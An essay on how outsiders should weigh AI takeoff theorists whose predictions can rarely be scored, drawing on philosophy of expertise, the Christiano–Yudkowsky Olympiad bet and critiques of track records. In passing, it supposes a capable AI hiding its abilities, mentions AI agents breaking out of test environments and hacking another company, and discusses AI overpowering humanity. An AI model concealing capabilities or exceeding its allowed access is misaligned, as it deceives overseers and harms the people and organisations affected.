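# How much weight to give AI takeoff theorists whose predictions mostly cannot be scored

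## The takeoff dispute and the outsider's problem

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff think it will be abrupt, with little warning in the economy or in earlier systems. Those who expect a slow takeoff think it will be steep but continuous, with large visible effects first. The word "slow" is a little misleading, because much of what people now call slow takeoff would count as moderate on an older scale by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the research group AI Impacts cites. On that scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

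The dispute took its current form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Scott Alexander (2022) summarizes both positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution: many people improve many technologies over decades, each invention makes others possible, and nobody can point to the day it happened. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions to research would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

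Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend), defended the gradualist view in 2018, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments and adding his own. His main argument is that whoever can build a very capable AI system this year could probably have built a slightly less capable one last year, and that the earlier system would already have been very valuable. Yudkowsky answers that some inventions have no useful lesser version. His examples are the nuclear bomb, which either works or doesn't, and the step from chimpanzees to humans, which brought language, mathematics and spaceships after hundreds of millions of years in which bigger brains had produced nothing similar. The two men disagree less than their reputations suggest, since Christiano gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

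Christiano also proposed a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test is therefore whether the world economy will grow at about 19% a year, a rate it has never come close to, for several years before it reaches 100%.

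A takeoff can pass the test and still be quite a shock. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output, which adds to it, triples every year. When AI output reaches 1, the total is 2, and a year later the total is 4, the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI output reaches 1, it is 1/81 and the total is about 1.01, so the economy almost doubles over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling and make this a slow takeoff. Yet three years before AI matches human output, it accounts for less than 4% of the economy.

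The test also measures AI's effects on the economy, which can differ from what AI is able to do. Yudkowsky thinks regulators could keep useful AI products off the market for years, and that a sufficiently capable AI with aims of its own might hide its abilities. Either would keep economic output flat while AI's abilities rose smoothly. A smooth rise over only two or three years could also fail the test, because firms would have had little time to put the weaker systems to use.

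Alexander points out that if takeoff is slow, people will see it coming, they can experiment on systems somewhat below human level, and governments will have time to get involved. If it is fast, whoever builds the first system to take off has to get the safety work right beforehand, without trial and error. The question is urgent in late 2026 because the AI systems in use are improving quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

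That shortens the expected wait for takeoff more than it clarifies how takeoff would unfold. Tom Davidson (2026) drew this distinction a week earlier in *Updates from METR report*, responding to another METR report. He moved strongly towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress will then accelerate into superintelligence. The second belief depends on whether better AI keeps speeding up AI research when computing power stays fixed, and Davidson still finds it plausible that limited computing power would be a bottleneck.

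### Deferring to someone

An outsider who has to plan around the takeoff dispute, and can't settle it alone, will be tempted to defer to someone else. Deference means moving one's belief or action towards another person's view because that person holds it. A reader who works through Christiano's argument, finds it sound and changes her mind has not deferred to Christiano, since the same argument in an anonymous pamphlet would have persuaded her too. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, separates epistemic deference, where one person thinks another knows better, from deference to authority, where an employee follows a boss's plan because that is the arrangement. Only epistemic deference is at issue with takeoff theorists, and it comes in degrees. In Cotton-Barratt's example, someone who leans towards one job while friends and family all favour another might follow their view if the choice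 was close, but overrule them if her own preference was clear.

Deference weight is the share of influence one person's view gets when several views are combined. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average, which multiplies each person's probability by that person's weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to one. For example, Christiano gives fast takeoff a probability of one in three, and a committed fast-takeoff theorist might give it 95%, a figure used here only for illustration. Equal weights give 64%, while giving Christiano four times the other theorist's weight gives 46%. The outsider can also include their own opinion in the average, with its own weight.

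Deferring to someone is different from taking their ideas seriously. A person can spend a month reading Yudkowsky, find three worries she had never considered, look into all three, and leave her probability of fast takeoff unchanged. Cotton-Barratt notes that one can ask for advice and let it guide one's thinking without deferring to the adviser. He does count taking someone's word on what to pay attention to as a kind of deference, and a useful one for beginners. Bad advice of this kind does little harm, because the beginner finds out it is bad by looking into it. People who say that a theorist "deserves a lot of weight" often confuse deferring to him with taking his ideas seriously, and I suspect this confusion causes a fair amount of the quarrelling over Yudkowsky in particular.

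The case for deferring is strong when someone wants an accurate answer above all and will work to find out whose judgement is better. Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring most for newcomers to a body of knowledge with something like agreed measures of progress. Takeoff theory seems to lack such measures, and he leaves fields like that out of his recommendation and says he is more confused about the right advice there.

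### Goldman's two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the outsider's position the novice/2-expert problem. A layperson faces two putative experts who contradict each other, and she either has no opinions of her own in their field or doesn't trust her opinions enough to judge the experts by them. The problem is whether she can still have good reason to believe one over the other.

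The word "putative" matters here because Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the strong sense holds a substantial body of true beliefs about the main questions of a field and can use it to answer new ones. Being less wrong than the general public is not enough. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and the state of the debate thoroughly, whether or not their own conclusions are right. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano are plainly experts on takeoff in the weak sense. It is unknown whether anyone is an expert in the strong sense, and quite possibly nobody is.

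Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use, starting with the arguments the experts give. She can check the exoteric statements in an argument but not the esoteric ones. The takeoff debate contains an unusual amount of exoteric material, such as the growth of the British economy and the history of the Wright brothers, which anyone can look up. The difficulty is in getting from such facts to a conclusion about AI, which is the step the theorists disagree about. Goldman says the novice can also use the arguments indirectly. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and the other never manages a rebuttal, she may infer that the first knows more, even if she can't judge the rebuttals. But Yudkowsky and Christiano each have an answer to nearly everything the other says, so this gives her little reason to favour either. Fluency is an even worse guide, because practised debaters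 are fluent whether or not they are right.

Next comes agreement from other experts. Counting heads seems natural, and Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it fails. Let H be the claim that takeoff will be fast, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. The force of X's belief as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Learning that Y agrees multiplies this by a second ratio, the chance that Y would go along with X if H were true divided by the chance if H were false. If X is twice as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false, a novice who starts at even odds moves to 67% on learning that X believes H. If Y reached the same view independently and is equally reliable, the novice moves on to 80%. But if Y would follow X four times out of five whether H was true or false, the second ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1. Goldman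 calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and the novice stays at 67% however many of them agree with X.

Few people have thought hard about takeoff, and they have been reading and arguing with one another since 2008. Thousands of readers followed the original debate on the blogs, and some of today's believers on both sides presumably got their view there. Cotton-Barratt describes how long chains of deferral hide how many people have worked a view out for themselves. A commenter on the essay adds that people who become experts on existential risk probably chose the field partly because of what they already believed. This doesn't mean that each side has only one independent opinion. Goldman accepts that someone who hears another person's reasons, looks for flaws and ends up agreeing adds some new evidence, and Christiano's reworking of Hanson's case seems to fit that description.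 But a survey showing that 60% of the field leans one way would be much weaker evidence than the number of respondents suggests.

Goldman's third kind of evidence is appraisals by meta-experts, which include degrees, professional licences and the ratings that specialists give one another. No institution licenses takeoff theorists. Hanson has standing as an economist and Christiano as a machine-learning researcher, while Yudkowsky has no formal credentials. But a credential in economics or machine learning shows mastery of that subject, and takeoff draws on both without belonging to either. A more basic problem is that nobody's skill at predicting takeoff has been verified by results yet. Goldman's novice can trust one specialist's rating of another because the chain of ratings includes someone whose skill she has verified that way.

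Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The takeoff theorists' interests don't differ so sharply. All three have defended their positions in public for years and would be embarrassed to be wrong. A fast takeoff makes theoretical safety work done in advance more valuable, and Yudkowsky has spent his career on that kind of research. A slow one favours experiments on existing systems and policy work, which many people do for a living. Expectations about takeoff may also influence careers, since people choose their work partly according to what they expect to happen. Goldman's rule favours the unbiased expert when only one of two is biased, so it doesn't favour any of the theorists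 here.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can often check a prediction later even if they can't assess it now. Hardly anyone can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day everyone in Santa Fe will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that the novice lacks, and the novice can recognise this without acquiring that knowledge. A track record is stronger evidence when it includes many successes and when the questions had many possible answers, because someone can get a yes-or-no question right by luck but can't land a spacecraft on the Moon that way. Takeoff is a single event that has not happened, and it is often framed as a choice between two answers. When Yudkowsky and Christiano looked in 2021 for questions to bet on that would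 resolve before takeoff, they found very little.

### Whether takeoff is a cognitive island

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* examines fields where Goldman's best source of evidence is unavailable. A cognitive island is a field in which only experts can tell who the experts are. The first condition for being an island is that non-experts have no test for expertise in the field. The second is that the field has no link to another field where they do have one. Car repair fails the first condition because a customer can see whether the car starts. Particle physics arguably meets the first but fails the second, since few people can judge a particle physicist's work, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anybody can see that reactors run. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely to be true islands.

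Takeoff meets the first condition for practical purposes, though not for the reason that morality does. Christiano wrote down a test that, in principle, anyone who can read a table of economic growth could apply. Nguyen himself remarks that a forecast of rain tomorrow isn't esoteric, only unverified as yet, and by that standard takeoff was never an island. But the test can be applied only once, at the end, after people have made the decisions it should have informed, and on Yudkowsky's view there may be nobody left to apply it. That makes it about as useful as no test to someone deciding in 2026 whom to believe.

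The second condition is harder to judge. Some subjects related to takeoff have good tests, among them economic growth, short-range forecasting and the measurement of AI progress. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Outsiders have begun to check these measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the horizons' doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Other evidence is not available to outsiders. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic, the AI company they were assessing, had redacted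 most of the evidence they found most informative.

Outsiders can use results in a neighbouring field to check a field's experts only if the two fields are linked. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, so a working reactor is evidence that the physicists are right. No comparable link obviously ties a correct forecast of next year's AI benchmarks to a correct view of takeoff, and whether skill at one carries over to the other is an empirical question. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamps" for fields where tests and links exist but are slow or obscure enough to leave outsiders nearly helpless for a time. He suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example, and takeoff may turn out to be another.

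In such places, a person risks falling into what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. The risk arises when she relies on experts to check her beliefs, uses those same beliefs to choose the experts, and has no independent way to discover that something has gone wrong. A novice with poor judgement then picks poor experts, who make her judgement worse, and she uses that worse judgement to pick again. This can happen even when everyone is diligent and honest and no propagandist cuts her off from other sources.

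A reader who finds the comparison with chimpanzees compelling may conclude that Yudkowsky understands takeoff more deeply than his critics, read more of his work, and learn to regard smooth economic curves as a distraction. A reader who starts out impressed by the curves may come to dismiss the chimpanzee comparison in the same way. Both grow more confident, but everything they have learned about takeoff was filtered through the taste in arguments they started with. They can't settle the disagreement by deferring to the best experts, because they will rank the experts differently. Nguyen considers the lack of a ranking that all sides accept an insurmountable problem on a true island.

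He is less pessimistic about people who already know something. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that a student later recognises as better than his own, the student has reason to think the adviser knows more, even where they first disagreed. This helps only if the student is already a roughly sound judge of arguments, and an outsider to the takeoff dispute can't confirm that he is.

Listening to everybody equally is not a reliable way out of this problem. Nguyen reports computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people who listened this way improved their beliefs only on the assumption that confident people were more often right. Without that assumption, the most entrenched beliefs spread. In the takeoff debate, one side sounds nearly certain and the leading figure on the other gives his opponents one chance in three, so listening equally could favor the first side merely because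 it is more confident. An outsider needs a check that doesn't depend on her own ability to judge arguments, and the obvious one is how the theorists' predictions have turned out so far.

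## What the theorists' own record can and cannot show

Yudkowsky has claimed that the years since 2008 make him look better than Hanson in their debate. If he had a track record in the usual sense, an outsider could check this claim without judging the arguments. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky has no such record, and gave four conditions for having one. Forecasters must write their forecasts down in advance. They must word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened. They must give probabilities or other numbers, so that others can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. And they must make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a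 recession, insists that nobody can predict when it will come, and takes credit each time the market falls.

### Three statements about AI

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that AI was likely at some point to become far smarter than anything else around in a matter of weeks or hours. He published this well in advance, and the timescale is fairly precise. But "likely" could mean 55% or 95%, he gave no date, and a single prediction can't establish a record.

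Hanson does no better. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, notes that Hanson praised CYC, a project to hand-write common-sense knowledge for computers, which now looks like a dead end. That was a public misjudgement but hardly a forecast, because praise for a project doesn't specify an event, date or probability. Hanson could say he admired CYC without expecting it to succeed. His view that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded brains does specify an event, but not a probability.

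Christiano's takeoff forecast is the best stated of the three. He published a test based on economic growth and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so his forecast meets or nearly meets the first three conditions. It fails the fourth, and nobody can score it until takeoff is over.

Believers in slow takeoff can stretch their view as well, as Christiano more or less admitted in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. Someone who can choose the measure afterwards can make almost any development look smooth. Christiano expected that the measures people were already tracking wouldn't jump, that Yudkowsky would point to new applications nobody had been tracking, and that he would reply that those applications weren't very valuable. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. He would say that it lay close to the trend in deep learning if one extended the trend backwards,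 and Yudkowsky would say that nobody had been measuring the trend at the time.

Some of Christiano's claims also could not yet be proved wrong in 2021. He expected that as AI became economically important, investors would crowd into every valuable niche and leave little room for sudden jumps in profit. But AI labs were still far from covering their costs, and Christiano said that spending in the hope of later profits was consistent with his view. Yudkowsky complained that this made the view impossible to falsify for the time being.

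Fast takeoff has had the same treatment. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant suggested that the old predictions would be borne out if AI went from barely reasoning to being beyond human comprehension within a couple of years. Buck Shlegeris, who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had understood Yudkowsky to be making a much stronger claim, that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity in days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky had contrasted "weeks or hours" with "years or decades", which supports Shlegeris's reading.

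Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected that almost nobody in the field meets Jotto999's standard, so critics shouldn't hold only Yudkowsky to it. He also thought that even a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks from each prominent person would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well those people reason about advanced AI. Jotto999 agreed that the standard applies to everyone, but answered that Yudkowsky is the one who keeps telling people how well he anticipates things. That seems a fair reason to criticise Yudkowsky's boasting, but it doesn't give an outsider reason to rank him below Hanson or Christiano, who also lack a formal record.

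### The search for a bet

A bet between two theorists can meet the first three conditions at once, and in 2021 Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. He suggested betting on AI benchmark scores one, two and five years ahead, investment in AI, the value of AI companies, the spread of self-driving cars, and the size of improvements reported in research papers. Yudkowsky had often said that the world keeps surprising people who think like Christiano. Christiano argued that if this were true, the two of them must predict some ordinary events differently, and Yudkowsky should be able to name some of those events.

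Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would find no trend to bet on. He described his own story as business as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that continues until it ends the world. Both stories begin with the same steady trends, so Yudkowsky expected Christiano to accept any trend he pointed to.

They tried several candidates anyway. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed to him more likely if Christiano was right: a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model, fairly good programmers earning $10 million a year, and a doubling of the world economy within four years. Christiano didn't expect the first two before the dangerous period either. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky couldn't have collected his winnings until the world was visibly about to end.

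They came closer on technical breakthroughs. Christiano said he would be surprised by a clever idea that helped more than spending four times as much on computing power, and that such gains should shrink as a field gets crowded. Yudkowsky brought up the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano looked up the original paper, which seemed to show a gain of about a hundredfold on English–German translation and tenfold on English–French. He said this surprised him and counted it as evidence against his view, though he still predicted that gains would shrink. The two never settled which fields were crowded enough to count, or how to measure a gain when companies don't publish the figures.

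They also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. Before betting at even 80%, Yudkowsky wanted to know how likely 7% growth was without much help from AI. He gave probabilities only for a different question, whether the proof would come before the end of the world. He said perhaps 65% if there was a fair amount of time left, and 40% if there were only about five years.

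The proof arrived almost exactly five years later, when world growth was still just under 3%. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and independent mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day. Had Yudkowsky bet at 80% against Christiano's one in three, this would have been a bigger win for him than the bet they made. Nobody can score it because they never agreed odds. Even if they had, they might now be arguing about whether a proof that a mathematician found with an AI counts as "automated".

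### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to pin down only one disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six hard problems. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first said under 4%. He then looked at past problems and medal thresholds, saw that solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, and raised his estimate to 8%.

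Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn gold, not just silver or bronze, under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and included a rule for identifying that problem. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so the result can't justify giving one of them more weight than the other. The main bet's deadline remained somewhat unclear because Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025 and Christiano of the contest itself, which takes place in July. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped the bet would follow the July version.

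In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language over two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. This fits the time limits. The bet had borrowed its definition from an existing challenge that also required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest. OpenAI had not done this, but Yudkowsky had said from the start that he wasn't predicting that part. An outsider can't easily verify when a company finished building an unreleased model. One commenter on Christiano's post thought the result came close to the standard but didn't quite meet it yet. The prediction market later resolved to yes, and Christiano, who had lost the bet, confirmed it.

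Christiano had worked out beforehand what the result would be worth. He said that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit for a win and that he himself would earn an eighth of a bit if Yudkowsky lost. The idea is to multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened, and then rescale so that the weights add up to 1. A bit is one doubling of the ratio between the weights. With 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for Christiano, the two possible results are

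gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, which is 1 bit for Yudkowsky;
no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10, which is about 0.13 bits for Christiano.

An outsider who began with equal weights would move to 67% for Yudkowsky and 33% for Christiano if an AI won a gold medal, and to about 48% and 52% if none did. Yudkowsky could gain more weight than he could lose, but the gain was much less likely. The outsider should have given gold a 12% chance, the average of the two forecasts. The weight she could expect to give Yudkowsky afterwards was therefore 0.12 × 67% + 0.88 × 48%, which comes to 50%, the same as her starting weight.

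In the previous section, averaging Christiano's one in three with another theorist's 95% gave fast takeoff a 64% chance. If the 95% represented Yudkowsky's view, his win would raise the average to 74%. Christiano had said that a gold medal might move his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady growth of AI models does. If he made that change too, the average would be 80%.

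That is a large change for one mathematics contest, and Christiano didn't recommend it. He first wrote that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight after a win. He then moved the sentence to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One reader proposed a factor of 1.05 instead of 2, which would move equal weights only to 51% and 49%. Christiano also listed reasons why the bet was weak evidence about takeoff. AI theorem-proving had no trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in it, it mattered little to the economy, and he had never worked in the field. His slow-takeoff argument is about crowded fields where a lot of money is at stake, and AI theorem-proving was not such a field.

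Yudkowsky also thought the gold medal unlikely, giving it a 16% chance. The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Yudkowsky scores 0.71 and Christiano 0.85, while someone who said 50% would score 0.25. In early 2022, one trader on the prediction market thought its 58% was far too high and bet it down to 40%, which scores 0.36 and still beats both theorists. A single event can't show that the market was better calibrated. But both theorists were badly surprised, and the bit Yudkowsky earned measures only how much better he did than Christiano.

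Even a full bit of evidence is not much. Moving from equal weights to 95% for one person takes slightly more than four bits, which means more than four independent wins of this size by the same person, and the two men found only one bet after days of trying.

### Garfinkel's list of errors

There are too few bets to judge the theorists by, so critics have gone back to what they wrote. The best-known attempt is by Garfinkel, who argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk from AI any more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. Garfinkel wrote this after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone.

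Garfinkel's two clearest examples are old. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Both dates have passed, and neither prediction came true. Garfinkel thinks the first is still relevant despite Yudkowsky's age at the time, because it so closely resembles Yudkowsky's current belief that a new technology will soon kill everyone and that few other people can see it.

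Garfinkel calls the rest of his examples more disputable. One is the 2008 debate, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI that could reprogram itself. Since then, progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating. Garfinkel thinks the prediction will very likely fail, but it hasn't yet, and he adds that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points. In the early 2010s, Yudkowsky also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, which Garfinkel thinks was much higher than his arguments then justified. An outsider who disagrees with Garfinkel about those arguments will not count the estimate as an error.

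The post acknowledged that its examples were cherry-picked. After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen them. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come away with the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He planned to argue this, using the examples that came to mind first. He then realised that he couldn't defend the claim that these were Yudkowsky's main predictions, and that they were quite plausibly a biased sample. A full accounting would have taken more time than he wanted to spend, so he dropped the claim and labelled the list cherry-picked. He called it a significant oversight that he hadn't told readers this from the start.

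He also conceded that the post did too little to support its conclusion about deference. He would have left out or qualified an example about whether we can infer how advanced AI will behave from mathematical results on rational choice. He narrowed his claim about takeoff: nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident that it would be fast, when supporters of that view hadn't yet answered many of the obvious objections. He stood by his main impression that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

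Such a list doesn't show how often Yudkowsky was wrong, because nobody has counted how many predictions he made. Six bad predictions out of eight would be damning, but six out of eighty would be unremarkable. Nor has anyone searched Hanson's and Christiano's old writings for errors as thoroughly. The two clear failures still show that Yudkowsky can be very confident about a technological catastrophe and be wrong, which gives an outsider good reason to treat his next expression of near-certainty with some caution. They are much weaker evidence that takeoff will be slow, or that Hanson and Christiano are better forecasters.

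The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the exercise unfair. In a reply to Garfinkel, he said that people who break new ground can't avoid a mixed track record, and that those with cleaner records have mostly never made a big claim, often because they didn't have the ideas that would have led to one. Ngo still thinks that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and would correct for it. Garfinkel answered that being unusually innovative doesn't mean that someone's probabilities deserve unusual weight.

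Ngo is right that silence should not count as accuracy. If Yudkowsky makes fifty bold claims and gets thirty wrong, while a cautious colleague makes none, the colleague has not beaten him at anything. But this only removes the colleague's advantage. It doesn't make Yudkowsky's probabilities more reliable, and thirty errors would still be a reason to expect more of them. (Ngo also has a different view of what deference is for, which is a separate question.)

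### Why the missing scores matter

In the takeoff debate, the predictions that have been scored are probably not much like the ones that can't be, so a theorist's short record may be biased as well as noisy. If the two kinds were similar, one could use the record, allow for a lot of luck, and wait for more results.

Theorists choose what to say and how precisely to say it. Yudkowsky rarely gives probabilities, for reasons he has explained. Christiano gives many more, but some of his best predictions are also missing from the public record. He has said that in 2013 he expected a computer to beat the best human Go players within a few years, and that inside OpenAI he gave at least a 25% chance that language models would improve with size as well as they later did. He offered these predictions to explain why he disagrees with Yudkowsky, and said they shouldn't particularly convince anyone else.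 He is right, and the same standard should apply to Yudkowsky's view of how he did against Hanson.

Ngo points out that some people report what they think after allowing for everyone else's opinion, while others report what their own reasoning suggests. Someone who reports the group's opinion will usually look better calibrated, even though they may have contributed nothing to it. Grading both kinds of report by the same rule therefore rewards people for deferring to one another.

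The subject also determines which predictions can be scored. A claim with a near date can be proved wrong once that date passes, which is why lists of Yudkowsky's errors include his prediction of nanotechnology by 2010. A claim that AI will leap ahead at some unspecified time can't be proved wrong until AI has passed human level without such a leap. A theorist who is reckless about dates therefore collects more failures, however good his picture of takeoff is. The questions that resolve early also tend to be ones on which fast and slow takeoff theorists agree, since both expect fairly ordinary trends for a while. Yudkowsky complained that he could think of milestones that would support Christiano's view before the end, but none that would support his own. This is partly bad luck and partly his own doing, since events before takeoff can't provide much support for a theory that allows nearly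 any of them.

So far, the people grading the theorists' predictions have had strong views of their own. Yudkowsky graded his debate with Hanson and thought he had won. Christiano went through the same debate and found that Hanson looked bad on some points, but that several of Yudkowsky's claims had aged poorly too. Garfinkel already had an impression of Yudkowsky when he picked his examples. Even an honest grader's expectations influence which statements seem important in a long debate full of vague ones.

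A commenter in the same 2025 discussion where Shlegeris recalled his time at MIRI reread part of the 2021 dialogue and reached a more modest conclusion. The commenter gave Christiano a mild advantage for predicting larger revenue, investment and effects on the world before human-level AI, and smoother improvement in AI's ability to write code. The commenter also credited Yudkowsky with the Olympiad bet and judged that Christiano had been wrong about the chipmaker Nvidia, though Christiano's remark had been an aside. The comparison was hard, the commenter found, partly because Yudkowsky mostly hadn't wanted to make confident predictions. This assessment might justify a weight of something like 55% for Christiano before taking the bet into account, but counting the bet as a full bit of evidence for Yudkowsky would more than reverse that advantage.

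In August 2026, someone asked the AI model Claude to read four documents from before 2015 and say how accurate or prescient they seemed, and which claims were most clearly wrong. The documents were a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk, Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that advanced AIs would share, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation that included Yudkowsky. He asked Claude to check its findings for mistakes but did not otherwise steer the assessments. According to his summary, Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book were mostly right about the nature of the problem but mostly wrong about what the technology would look like. Claude concluded that Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the 2013 conversation.

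He said that he hadn't vetted the assessments, which is reason enough to give them little weight for now. All four documents also came from people worried about AI, and Hanson's side of the 2008 debate was not included. He had taken part in the 2013 conversation himself, and he ran the exercise just after OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked into another company, the kind of event those writers had warned about. A verdict of "right about the problem, wrong about the technology" also doesn't settle how fast takeoff would be, since that depends on both.

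An AI grader could still be an improvement. It can read all 741 pages of the published Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, extract every prediction from both sides before judging any of them, and apply the same rule to each. That would give the total number of predictions, which Garfinkel's list lacks. But somebody would still have to choose the rule, and the grader couldn't recover probabilities that the debaters never stated.

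### When good records mislead

The philosopher Alice Huang shows in *Track Records* that even perfect records can lead a community astray, so longer and fairer records may not be enough for outsiders. She first mentions some familiar difficulties. The best scientists may get more questions wrong because they work on the hardest ones, and experts may speak in public mostly about controversial matters, where errors are common. Both could apply to people who write about takeoff. She then sets these difficulties aside and asks what problems remain.

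In her computer model, a community of scientists tries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, though some update more accurately than others. Everyone can see everyone else's average Brier score, which measures how well they have predicted the tosses so far. Each scientist then moves part of the way towards the average opinion of those with the best records. In a second version of the model, the scientists still rank one another but ignore one another's opinions.

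Listening to the best forecasters made the community less accurate on average over 600 runs. It also made a scientist's standing a much worse guide to their accuracy. In the early rounds, some scientists have good records through luck, and the others shift their beliefs towards theirs. By the time luck has evened out, everyone believes roughly the same thing, so their records are too similar to show who is more accurate. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who says 72% has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who says 70%, and it would take a huge number of tosses to detect the difference.

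Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved somewhat when half the scientists chose at random whom to listen to, and it improved a great deal when everyone waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone.

The model is much simpler than the takeoff debate. It also describes a community whose members learn from one another, whereas a lone outsider who defers to Yudkowsky doesn't change what Yudkowsky believes. But that outsider will probably choose whom to trust partly by reputation, and the model shows how early luck can distort reputations. Takeoff theorists also face a harder task than Huang's scientists, who all worked on the same question and learned the result of each prediction immediately. Yudkowsky and Christiano have settled one bet since 2021, on a contest that, by Christiano's account, had little bearing on their deeper disagreements. If readers move towards Yudkowsky because of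 that bet, and the next generation of researchers learns the subject from those readers, one lucky call could carry far more weight than the single bit it was worth.

Huang's more effective remedy was patience, but she doubts that real communities can always wait. They certainly can't with takeoff, because it will happen only once and people have to decide before it does. Anyone who wants fifty observations of a theorist's judgement will have to use the theorist's answers to questions on other subjects.

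## Borrowing a record from related questions

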